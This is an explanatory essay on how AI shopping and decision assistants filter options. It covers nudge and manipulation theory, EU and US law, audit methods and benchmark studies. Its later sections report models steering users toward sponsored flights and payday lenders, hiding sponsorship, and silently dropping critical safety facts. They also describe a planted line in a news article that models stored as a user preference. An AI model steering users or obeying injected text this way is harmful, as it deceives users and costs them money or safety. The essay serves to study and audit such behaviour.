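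The reader also compared marketing worlds to *overfitting*, where a model learns the quirks of its data instead of the underlying pattern. Armstrong thought the comparison was close but not exact, because the AI is pursuing the wrong target (people's approval) and may be doing so very accurately. More data is a standard way to reduce overfitting, but more data about what people approve of would only make such an AI better at winning approval.

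The hardest objection was that the arrangement makes little sense, because people who trust the AI can ask it directly what would be good, and people who don't trust it shouldn't let it design their future. Armstrong accepted this as another reason not to rely on AI that is merely constrained and doesn't share people's goals. The objection is weaker for everyday choices. A shopper can try on shoes at home and return them if they hurt, so she can use an assistant she doesn't fully trust. A 30-year mortgage is much harder to undo, so an assistant that proposes one needs much closer checking.

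## Telling acceptable filtering from manipulation

An assistant that can steer a shopper to almost any pair of shoes by choosing which ones she sees does nothing wrong if it shows her the pairs she would want to see. Philosophers define manipulation differently, so they disagree about whether showing her other pairs would manipulate her. Designers can't ignore this disagreement, because the same filter can be manipulation under one definition and good service under another.

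### Nudges and filters

Mild influence on people's choices is usually called a *nudge*, a term from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). They call the setting in which people choose the *choice architecture*, and they define a nudge as any aspect of it that predictably changes what people do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it forbids an option.

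A hard filter therefore isn't a nudge, because the person can no longer choose the options it removes. A soft filter is a nudge only if reaching the hidden options takes little effort. If the delivery app moves the cheeseburger to the second screen, it nudges the man toward soup. But if he has to scroll through 40 screens to find the burger, the filter isn't a nudge, because he can't easily avoid it. Thaler and Sunstein call this kind of friction "sludge". UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets people subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel.

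A soft filter can also work like a hard one when people don't know what is missing. A shopper who has never heard of a small shoemaker can't search for its shoes, however easy the search would be.

The definition of a nudge covers how an influence works but not its purpose, so a designer who shows that her filter is a nudge still has to defend what it is for. A cafeteria manager who puts a snack at eye level because its supplier bribed him is also nudging. Thaler and Sunstein defend only nudges that aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", an approach they call libertarian paternalism.

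### Why no menu is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein imagine a school-food director, Carolyn, who discovers that rearranging the food in her cafeterias changes how much children eat of many items by as much as 25%. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, to maximize profits, or to sell the products of whichever suppliers pay the largest bribes. She could also try to stay neutral by arranging it at random, but then children at some schools would eat worse than children at others. She can't match what the children would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the arrangement. Since she has to arrange the food somehow, Thaler and Sunstein think she should do it for the children's benefit.

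The argument applies even more strongly to an assistant, because it can't show a thousand pairs of shoes at once, and even a complete list has to put one pair first.

But somebody may still misuse an influence that nobody can avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a man traveling to a job interview on a crowded subway. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out the door just as it closes. The example shows that a deliberate influence needs its own justification, but not that every deliberate influence is wrong. The bump is so bad because it harms the rival, and Carolyn's fruit harms nobody.

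An assistant likewise has to list some lamp first, so its designer can't avoid having some influence on the shopper. But the designer can keep the assistant from picking the lamp that pays the highest commission, hiding the reason for the choice, or waiting to offer the lamp until the shopper's data suggest that she is tired.

Thaler and Sunstein think the best safeguard against bad choice architecture is freedom to choose. This is plausible in a cafeteria, where a child can see the whole counter, but much less reassuring when an assistant shows a shopper only five of a thousand pairs of shoes.

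### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their decision. Persuasion offers people reasons, and coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but both usually happen in the open. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel that they didn't understand their own motives.

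On this account, some nudges are manipulative. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. Nutrition labels are not, because they are visible and encourage reflection. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation can still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm to people's autonomy.

The main difficulty is that people can manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and guilt trips are often just as obvious. A shopping assistant could guilt-trip a mother by asking whether she really wants to save money on her baby's stroller. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing, and that once someone notices an influence, she can take it into account like any other. This reply fits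 subtle guilt trips better than nagging, which wears people down even when they know what is happening.

### Manipulation as leading people astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers, which are beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Deliberately leaving out relevant facts can be manipulative, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go toward salaries and other overhead.

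This account covers some open influences that the first one excludes. Suppose the delivery app puts the cheeseburger first because its designer expects the man to give in against his own judgment. He can see the burger and knows that it tempts him, so the influence may not be hidden. Noggle still counts deliberately tempting him this way as manipulation, because it makes him want most what he thinks he shouldn't have.

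The ideal settings are those the influencer believes in, so an advertiser who sincerely believes his own exaggerated claims isn't manipulating anyone, even if he uses music and attractive models instead of arguments. Noggle accepts this awkward result, comparing the advertiser to someone who isn't lying when he sincerely preaches that the earth is flat. Such a person may still do wrong in other ways.

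The result is more troubling for software, because a filter trained to maximize a company's revenue may learn to drop cheap products without anyone intending to mislead shoppers. Neither Noggle nor Susser and colleagues would clearly count this as manipulation, because both require an intention. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless", meaning that people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to them. A company that checks only whether its menus raise revenue fits this description well.

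Another gap is pressure, and in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle concedes that trickery covers only some of the clear cases of manipulation. Noggle later proposes that manipulative pressure also causes a mistake, that of acting against one's own better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether pressure works this way. The encyclopedia also describes Shlomo Cohen's more skeptical view that no single definition fits every case and that influences are only more or less like the clearest examples of manipulation.

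### Can removing an option be manipulation?

Noggle's original paper distinguishes manipulation from "maneuvering", which means limiting another person's options without influencing that person's thinking. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves people's options alone and distorts how they decide. A hard filter might therefore seem incapable of being manipulative.

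But a filter usually affects beliefs as well as options. Suppose two apps show a shopper the same five lamps. One labels them "lamps from our own brand", and the other labels them "the best lamps for you". Both apps have removed the same competitors, but only the second app's label suggests that nothing better was available. If that app's designer knows this is false, the filter is manipulative on Noggle's account because of what it leads her to believe about the missing lamps.

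### Hypernudges

Carolyn's arrangement is the same for every child in the line. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term *hypernudge* for choice architecture that a system continuously adapts to each person using data. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* lists four features that the researcher Stuart Mills uses to distinguish hypernudges from ordinary nudges: they are personalized, change in real time, rely on predictions, and are easy to miss.

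A tailored filter can exploit one person's weaknesses at a particular moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertising. Tailoring also makes a filter harder to notice, because a shopper who compares her options with a friend's can't tell whether the differences reflect their tastes or something else.

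Repeated exposure can also change what people like. Villiger (2026) points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that a film service could therefore improve its predictions without learning a viewer's tastes, by showing her films she only moderately enjoys until she likes them more.

A filter can be a hypernudge without being manipulative. A navigation app updates its routes every few seconds from the driver's location and predicted traffic, and few drivers know how it chooses. The app has all four features of a hypernudge, yet it takes drivers where they asked to go. A pre-ticked box that adds insurance to every order can trick people even though it is the same for everyone. The term is better understood as a warning about how much power a system has than as a test of whether the system misuses it.

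### Four filters

The accounts differ on four common kinds of filter. The first two answer columns show whether each filter would be manipulation, and the last shows whether it would be a hypernudge.

| Filter | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Yeung's hypernudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes unsafe products | No | No | No |
| Hides junk food at the person's request | No | No | If it adapts to him |
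| Hides junk food unasked, for his own good | Plausibly, if he can't easily tell | Not if the designer is sincere | If it adapts to him |
| Drops cheaper items that pay no commission | Yes, if concealed | Yes, if meant to mislead | If it adapts to her |

**Unsafe products.** A father asks for a crib mattress, and the assistant leaves out two models that their makers have recalled. It may not tell him about the omission, but it isn't exploiting a weakness, and nobody is trying to mislead him. This is a hard filter and therefore not a nudge, but it is the easiest of the four cases to defend. However, a company could use safety as a pretext, for example to remove a rival's phone chargers. The assistant could let the father check by naming the recalled models and linking to the recall notices.

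On Sunday, a man asks his food delivery app to hide burgers on weeknights. By Wednesday he may have forgotten, but he could easily find out why the app shows no burgers. On Noggle's account, the app is helping his desires match his own judgment, much as a therapist might. If it also uses his location and the time of day to predict when he is about to give in, it becomes a hypernudge, though one that works on his behalf.

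His request doesn't justify every method. If the app told him the burger restaurant had closed, it would be lying to help him keep his resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be right on balance, but an honest way of supporting her would have been better.

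The accounts disagree about an app that quietly hides burgers, without being asked, because its designer thinks the man should eat better. The app relies on his tendency to order from whatever he sees, so Susser and colleagues would probably treat it like the cafeteria. For Noggle, a designer who sincerely believes that soup is what he has most reason to eat isn't leading him astray, though she may still be wrong to ignore his right to reject her advice. Her sincerity no longer clears her of manipulation if she labels the shortened menu "everything open near you", because she would then be trying to give him a false belief.

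The disagreement matters less in practice, because on both accounts hiding the burgers could be wrong, and is easier to defend if the app tells him and lets him turn the filter off. Benefiting him isn't enough by itself to justify the filtering, since most people think that manipulating someone for her own good can still wrong her. Stronger reasons might justify more interference, such as hiding casinos from someone with a gambling addiction. Even then, an open method would be better if it worked.

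**Cheaper items without a commission.** A shopper wants a reading lamp. Two lamps are equally good, but one costs $40 and earns the assistant's maker nothing, while the other costs $60 and earns it a 10% commission. The assistant leaves out the $40 lamp, so she pays $20 more so that the company can earn $6. If the company conceals this, it exploits her assumption that the menu is a fair selection. If its designers know that the cheaper lamp matters to her and leave it out to make the other look like good value, they are also manipulating her in Noggle's sense. This is the same as Carolyn's bribery option, except that the shopper never sees the rival product.

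If a shopping assistant leaves out a cheaper lamp for every shopper because the lamp's seller doesn't pay the assistant's company, that isn't a hypernudge, but treating all shoppers alike doesn't make the filtering acceptable. It would be a hypernudge if the assistant left out the lamp only for people whose data suggests they rarely compare prices. The filtering would be much less clearly manipulative if the company said prominently that it lists only sellers who pay it, because a shopper who understood this could look elsewhere for a cheaper lamp.

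### Four tests for a designer

A designer can judge a filter by asking four questions that draw on what the accounts have in common, without first settling the philosophical debate.

*Does the person know the options were filtered?* Most people realize that an assistant hasn't shown them every shoe on sale, but may not know what rule it used. The assistant can tell them with a line such as "5 of 212 pairs, chosen for ankle support and price", if that is the rule it really used.

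*Could she find what the filter removed?* The assistant could link to a list of the missing options, grouped by reason. With a hard filter, it can still name the recalled mattresses without offering to sell them. But a list of burgers would defeat the purpose for the man who asked not to see them. A note that the app has hidden 12 dishes at his request, with a link to his settings, would be enough.

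One test is whether the person would endorse the actual reason for the filtering, including any commission. She can endorse it without believing that the menu contains the best possible option. Villiger argues that limiting oneself to an assistant's suggestions can be rational when finding something better would take more time than it is worth. Villiger assumes, however, that the assistant is unbiased and that people can roughly judge its accuracy. Designers should ask new users as well as regular ones whether they endorse the reason, because the filter may already have shaped what regular users want.

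*Does the effect survive disclosure?* If people would choose differently once they understood the filter and its purpose, its effect depends on their not knowing. The man who asked the app to hide burgers will probably still order soup if reminded of his request, but the shopper will probably not buy the $60 lamp after learning that the filter hid a $40 one.

The last question needs care, because people can see a disclosure without taking it in. In the book experiment, most of the chatbot's influence remained despite warnings and labels, but that doesn't show the influence was acceptable. A good filter can also lose its effect if the man orders a burger because the reminder irritates him.

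A filter can fail one test and still be acceptable. Someone who asks a travel app for a surprise weekend has agreed not to see the rejected destinations, and doesn't want to see them. But a filter is hard to justify if people don't know about it, can't see what it removed and wouldn't endorse it.

The timing of the menu matters too. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways for an AI to present a recommendation. It can recommend something immediately so that the person anchors on it, wait for her initial choice and then suggest an alternative, or ask whether she wants to see alternatives. The paper would reserve the first method for cases where the AI is confident and has a better record than people do. Even then, that method deliberately uses anchoring bias, so on the hidden-influence account it needs a justification that the other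 two don't. The paper doesn't test how people respond.

### The law in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. It covers subliminal and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behavior, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An assistant whose filtering leads someone to pay $20 too much for a lamp would probably not meet that test, but one that hides safer loans from someone in financial trouble might.

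The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 17, 2024, has no such threshold. Its Article 25 bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, but it doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. These duties clearly apply to marketplaces, but a chatbot that only writes answers may not count as an online platform.

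The closest existing rule for the commission case is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It bans search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking, and a higher commission can count as such a payment. A company that openly favored the $60 lamp could therefore comply with the rule.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to Commission figures in TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative marketing, which costs consumers about €10.3 billion a year. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit *dark patterns*, interface designs that deceive or manipulate consumers into decisions they would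 not otherwise make.

Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives examples of what the ban would cover. One is making people click "I don't like good deals" to leave a mailing list. This pressure is open, so lawmakers have not limited manipulation to covert influence. Another example is the pre-ticked box, which is a kind of default. Thaler and Sunstein recommend defaults for retirement savings, where they expect most employees to benefit, but a default that adds an item to a shopping basket mainly benefits the seller.

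The proposal also covers AI agents that conclude contracts. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), businesses would have to let consumers set preferences and decide at first use which purchases need their confirmation, such as those above a certain price. Consumers could change that decision at any time. These rules would give people control over the purchase, but they would do less for someone who confirms every purchase herself without knowing which options the assistant left out.

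The European Parliament and member states still have to consider the proposal, and there is no timetable. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that technology companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued before the proposal's publication that existing law was enough. The proposal would let adults switch off addictive features such as autoplay, but some members of the Parliament want it to go further. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member, objects that a switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. Her political group wants such features off by default. Anyone designing a filter also has to decide whether it is on or off by default, and most people will keep whichever setting they start with.

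### The law in the United States

US regulators rely mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and apply it case by case. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over sign-up and cancellation screens, which the FTC said enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made canceling difficult. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle. Investigators can examine such screens much more easily than a menu that an assistant writes for one person.

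Regulators have been more cautious about ranking. Srinivasan writes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the FTC investigated Google for favoring its own services in search results and closed the case in 2013 without finding a violation. In 2025, a federal court restricted Google's exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini app but didn't address how AI assistants present information.

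Srinivasan proposes a standard of "assistant neutrality" under Section 5. People could easily change which assistant their phone's button or wake word opens, and assistants would have to disclose the sources behind their answers. Competing assistants would also get access to search indexes on fair terms. The standard deliberately doesn't cover how companies rank results, so an assistant could comply fully and still leave out the $40 lamp.

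## Testing a filter for steering and correcting it

A company can steer shoppers without knowing it. If its assistant leaves out the $40 reading lamp and sales of the $60 one rise, the company can't tell from the sales figures whether the assistant steered people or found them a better lamp. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, makes this point about travel-booking assistants and adds that laws against manipulation identify the harm but don't specify how to measure it. To measure it, a designer has to record what the filter does, change one thing at a time and count what people pick.

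### An audit, step by step

The audit starts with a log in which the assistant records, for every session, the full set, the menu and the rule that removed each missing lamp, such as "over budget". The program that removed the lamps should write this log, because an explanation that a language model writes afterward may not match what happened. The designer can then compare how often the filter removed lamps with similar prices and ratings. If it removed 60% of those from brands that pay no commission and 40% of those from brands that do, the gap suggests that commissions affect the filter but doesn't prove it, since the brands that pay may also be in stock more often. The log can't include lamps that the search never found, so she should occasionally check it against an independent catalog.

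She also has to compare the log with what the shopper read. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer wants to cancel one garden hose, but the store can cancel only whole orders. One AI agent told the customer about this rule, and the customer kept the order. Another agent, which had to reason privately before each step, left the rule out of its reply, and the customer agreed to cancel.

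Next, the designer gives a small random share of shoppers a longer menu, or one drawn at random from the lamps that meet their requirements. If lamps that earn a commission get 30% of the picks from random menus and 45% from the filter's menus, the filter is shifting picks toward them. A good filter would also change what people pick, so she should compare how often people return lamps from each kind of menu. The assistant can use the same sessions to learn people's tastes.

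She can then put individual lamps back on the menu. If shoppers rarely pick the lamps the filter removed for bad reviews but often pick those it removed as "less relevant", the relevance rule is probably wrong.

The most direct test of commercial steering is to change which lamp carries the commission while keeping the request and the lamps the same. The designer can replay old requests without involving any customers. She should run each version several times, because an assistant often gives different answers to the same question. *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies the same principle to ads in chatbot answers, varying where the ad appears and whether it is labeled while keeping the question, answer and ad the same. It includes 18,576 human judgments.

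Finally, she asks people a week or two later whether they stand by their picks. A general question isn't enough, since few people in the sponsored-book experiment could tell which books the chatbot had promoted. She should also show each buyer two or three lamps that the filter removed and ask whether they would have preferred one, because someone may be happy with a $60 lamp until they see the $40 one.

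### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose 30% of picks are sponsored when the filter has no access to commissions, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 35% when it does. The number of sessions she needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.35. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370. Smaller effects need far more sessions.

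| Rise in sponsored picks | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 350 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% to 31% | 33,000 |

The formula treats sessions as independent, so each should come from a different person.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the test ends with 32% sponsored picks in one group and 30% in the other. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points, so the test hasn't ruled out the 5-point rise it was designed to detect. On a site with a million sessions a month, a rise of that size would mean 50,000 more sponsored picks each month.

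Liu's experiment shows how a small test can miss a real effect. One language model wrote sales messages for trips, with instructions to maximize commission. Two others played travelers, who read either the sales message or a plain statement of the price, the extras and the commission. A fixed formula then used their impressions to decide whether they accepted the trip. In 143 pairs of decisions with the same traveler and trip, the sales message turned 12 of the first traveler model's refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal, which raised its acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points.

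With the second model, five decisions changed, all toward acceptance. Five changes were too few for a significant result, because they would all go the same way by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. Liu later extended the test to 270 pairs. Eight decisions changed, again all toward acceptance, and the result was significant.

A test can also miss steering by examining the wrong stage. Liu kept the trip fixed, so the method can't detect an assistant that steers by choosing which trips to offer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines steering even earlier, in the questions an assistant asks. For example, an assistant might ask a shopper about battery life because the sponsored laptop has the best battery, and never ask about weight, which she cares about more. A recommender with no information about sponsors could then suggest the sponsored laptop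 based on her honest answers.

An average can hide steering that affects only some shoppers. If sponsored picks rise from 30% to 45% among a tenth of shoppers, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points, and the designer would need almost 15,000 sessions per test group to detect the change.

The measurement itself may be faulty. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, used one language model to judge whether others had recommended sponsored flights. At first, the judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, so sponsored flights appeared to be recommended only 4.7% of the time, whereas earlier work implied about 65%. A designer can catch such faults by including some answers she knows are steered.

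A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because the sponsored option is sometimes the best one. A rise in sponsored picks is worrying when the extra picks cost more, are returned more often, or when people who see both prefer an option the filter removed.

### Telling satisfied use from compulsive use

An assistant can also steer people toward using it more. Kleinberg and colleagues propose ways to tell whether people stay because they are satisfied or because they are acting on impulse. One way is to compare survey answers with session length.

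Two viewers in the feed model each gain 4 from every video they want and lose 1 in time on every video they watch. The satisfied viewer has a 0.8 chance of wanting another video and, once she has had enough, a 0.4 chance of staying on impulse. For the hooked viewer, these chances are 0.4 and 0.8. Both watch 5.7 videos on average, and sessions of any given length are equally common for both, so only a survey after each session could tell them apart.

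| Videos in the session | Value to the satisfied viewer | Value to the hooked viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 26.0 | −2.0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the probability for impulse is the higher of the two, the value of a session falls once sessions are long enough. A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. But it shouldn't simply minimize regret, because people who never visit have no regret.

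Another sign is how many people come back. Suppose a change lengthens the average visit from 20 to 30 minutes while daily visitors fall from 1,000 to 600. Total viewing time has dropped by 10%, but a platform that studies only the people who stayed will count the change as a success because the average visit is longer.

The platform can also suggest breaks. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on, while someone who was there on impulse may reconsider and leave. If many people leave right after a break, or more people switch on break reminders as the platform becomes more engaging, impulse probably drives much of the viewing. Some would have left anyway, so the platform should suggest breaks at random moments and compare those sessions with uninterrupted ones.

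For the delivery app, the equivalent warning sign would be that the man orders more often, rates his dinners lower the next morning, and cancels orders when the app asks him to wait a minute.

### What benchmarks of language models have found

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The instructions encouraged the model to favor sponsored airlines but didn't require it. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results.

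Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. This appears to be the study Landes reported, although Landes gave the number of models as 15. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a second test, users named the unsponsored airline they wanted. When a model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The study measures how far models go along with a mild request from a company. It doesn't measure whether they favor sponsors unprompted.

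Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study, and found similar behavior. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time when one judge model scored the replies, but 65% and 71% when two others scored the same replies. A designer should therefore use one judge throughout and give more weight to changes in the rate than to its level. The researchers also searched replies for lenders' names, which requires no judge, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials in which users described financial distress.

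An assistant can also steer a person by leaving out a fact. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, changing only what the assistant remembered about the user. Storing "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that missed a critical fact from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. In 78% to 96% of these cases, depending on the model, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing.

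The preference could also come from text the user didn't write. Cahyono added one visible line addressed to AI assistants to a news article that the user asked the model to summarize. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it to memory every time as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings. After that, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out a critical fact. Asked where to run a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning", without the warning about carbon monoxide. On choices that depend on a person's values, such as which type of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked for the user without explaining the trade-off 80% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 95% of the time. With neutral memory, they almost never did. The line didn't affect GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. The scenarios were invented, and other language models graded the answers.

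*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured respect for user agency more broadly, with 3,000 tests of six behaviors on 25 models. In one set of tests, a user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and money. The model scores well if it helps the user act on the odd value. Scores averaged 42% on this behavior, 39% on leaving major life decisions to the user and 24% on asking for missing information.

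Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values, so a designer who looked only at the overall score would miss this weakness. People also disagree about what supports agency, and individual raters agreed with one another less than the judge model agreed with the average human rating. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

None of these results can replace a test of the designer's own product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that in most research on AI shopping recommendations, researchers send questions they wrote themselves through developers' interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps people use. Outsiders can study real use without the assistant's own records by measuring how often people visit a product after an assistant names it, as Iannelli and Ai propose. But a high rate shows only that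 the assistant influences people, not whether it does so through good advice or steering.

### Comparing the repairs

**Disclosing removals** tells users that something is missing but doesn't restore it. The book experiment showed a similar weakness in labels. Cahyono told models never to leave out critical facts when simplifying, and to say so if they had left out details. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but Gemini still missed a critical fact in 58%, down from 68%. Four of the five models restored more of the content when they first listed the must-know points without access to the user's profile and then simplified. A shopping assistant could do the same by choosing the essential options and warnings before it personalizes the menu.

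**Letting people see more options** allows them to recover from a bad filter, but the experiments with distorted photos suggest that it can lower accuracy when the filter is good. It also lets the designer count how often people open the longer list and pick from it.

In the flight tests, Maier and colleagues tried **filters that users set** by adding one short request to the user's message and measuring how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

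| Request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the last request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. It suited these flights, which differed mainly in price, but few shoppers want the cheapest shoes. The models were also given both flights, so the results don't show that a table would bring back an option the search had dropped.

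Users' requests still worked better than the company's. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time despite the same kind of instruction. This is another reason to hide commissions from the model instead of asking it to ignore them.

User-set filters depend on people knowing what to ask for, and they can affect decisions they weren't meant to cover, as the preference for short answers did. The assistant should list the preferences it has saved, along with where each came from and which decisions each one covers.

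**Separate menus for separate desires** would give the teacher one list for work, one for friends and one for television. If she chooses a list in advance, the other options don't tempt her while she decides, though she can still reach them with a tap. Separate lists also make the data easier to interpret. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a feed mixing several kinds of content behaves like their average, so a designer could miss a compulsive kind among satisfying ones. These arguments come from models of behavior, so a designer should test them on real users.

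With **evaluative AI**, the person proposes an option first, whereas decision aids usually start with a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence. A doctor would propose a diagnosis, even one the system rates as unlikely, and see which symptoms support it and which don't.

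Miller argues that people tend either to ignore recommendations or to follow them even when they are wrong, and that adding explanations often doesn't help because people don't engage with them. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. But people may not enjoy the extra work in practice. In an experiment Miller cites, measures such as making people decide before seeing the AI's answer slightly reduced overreliance but didn't significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

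Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions by someone who is accountable for them and has time to think, so it suits choosing a mortgage better than choosing dinner. Its main weakness for correcting filters is that people can't propose options they have never heard of. The evidence can also be selective. An assistant could ask for the person's own options first, then add a few others and give the same kinds of evidence about all of them.

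After any repair, the designer should use new sessions to repeat the test that revealed the problem. The table lists common failures, their signs, and the repairs to try first.

| Failure | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The filter favors options that pay the company | The menu changes when only the commission changes | Keep commissions out of the questions, search, ranking and descriptions |
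| The filter removes options people want | People often pick restored options | Correct the removal rule and link to the removed options |
| The search misses good options | An independent catalog has suitable options that aren't in the log | Search more sources |
| Descriptions steer the pick | Picks from the same menu change when plain facts replace the text | Describe every option with the same kinds of facts |
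| Personalization removes warnings | Critical facts disappear when the assistant uses the person's profile | List the must-know facts before using the profile |
| The assistant settles a question of values | It names one option without the trade-off | Offer the best option for each desire |
| The filter steers one group | The average looks normal, but one group's picks shift | Test large groups separately |
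| People stay on impulse | Longer sessions get worse ratings, fewer people return and many leave at breaks | Shorten the menu, add breaks and stop optimizing for time spent |
| People accept whatever comes first | Picks follow the order when the designer shuffles it | For important decisions, ask for the person's own candidates first |
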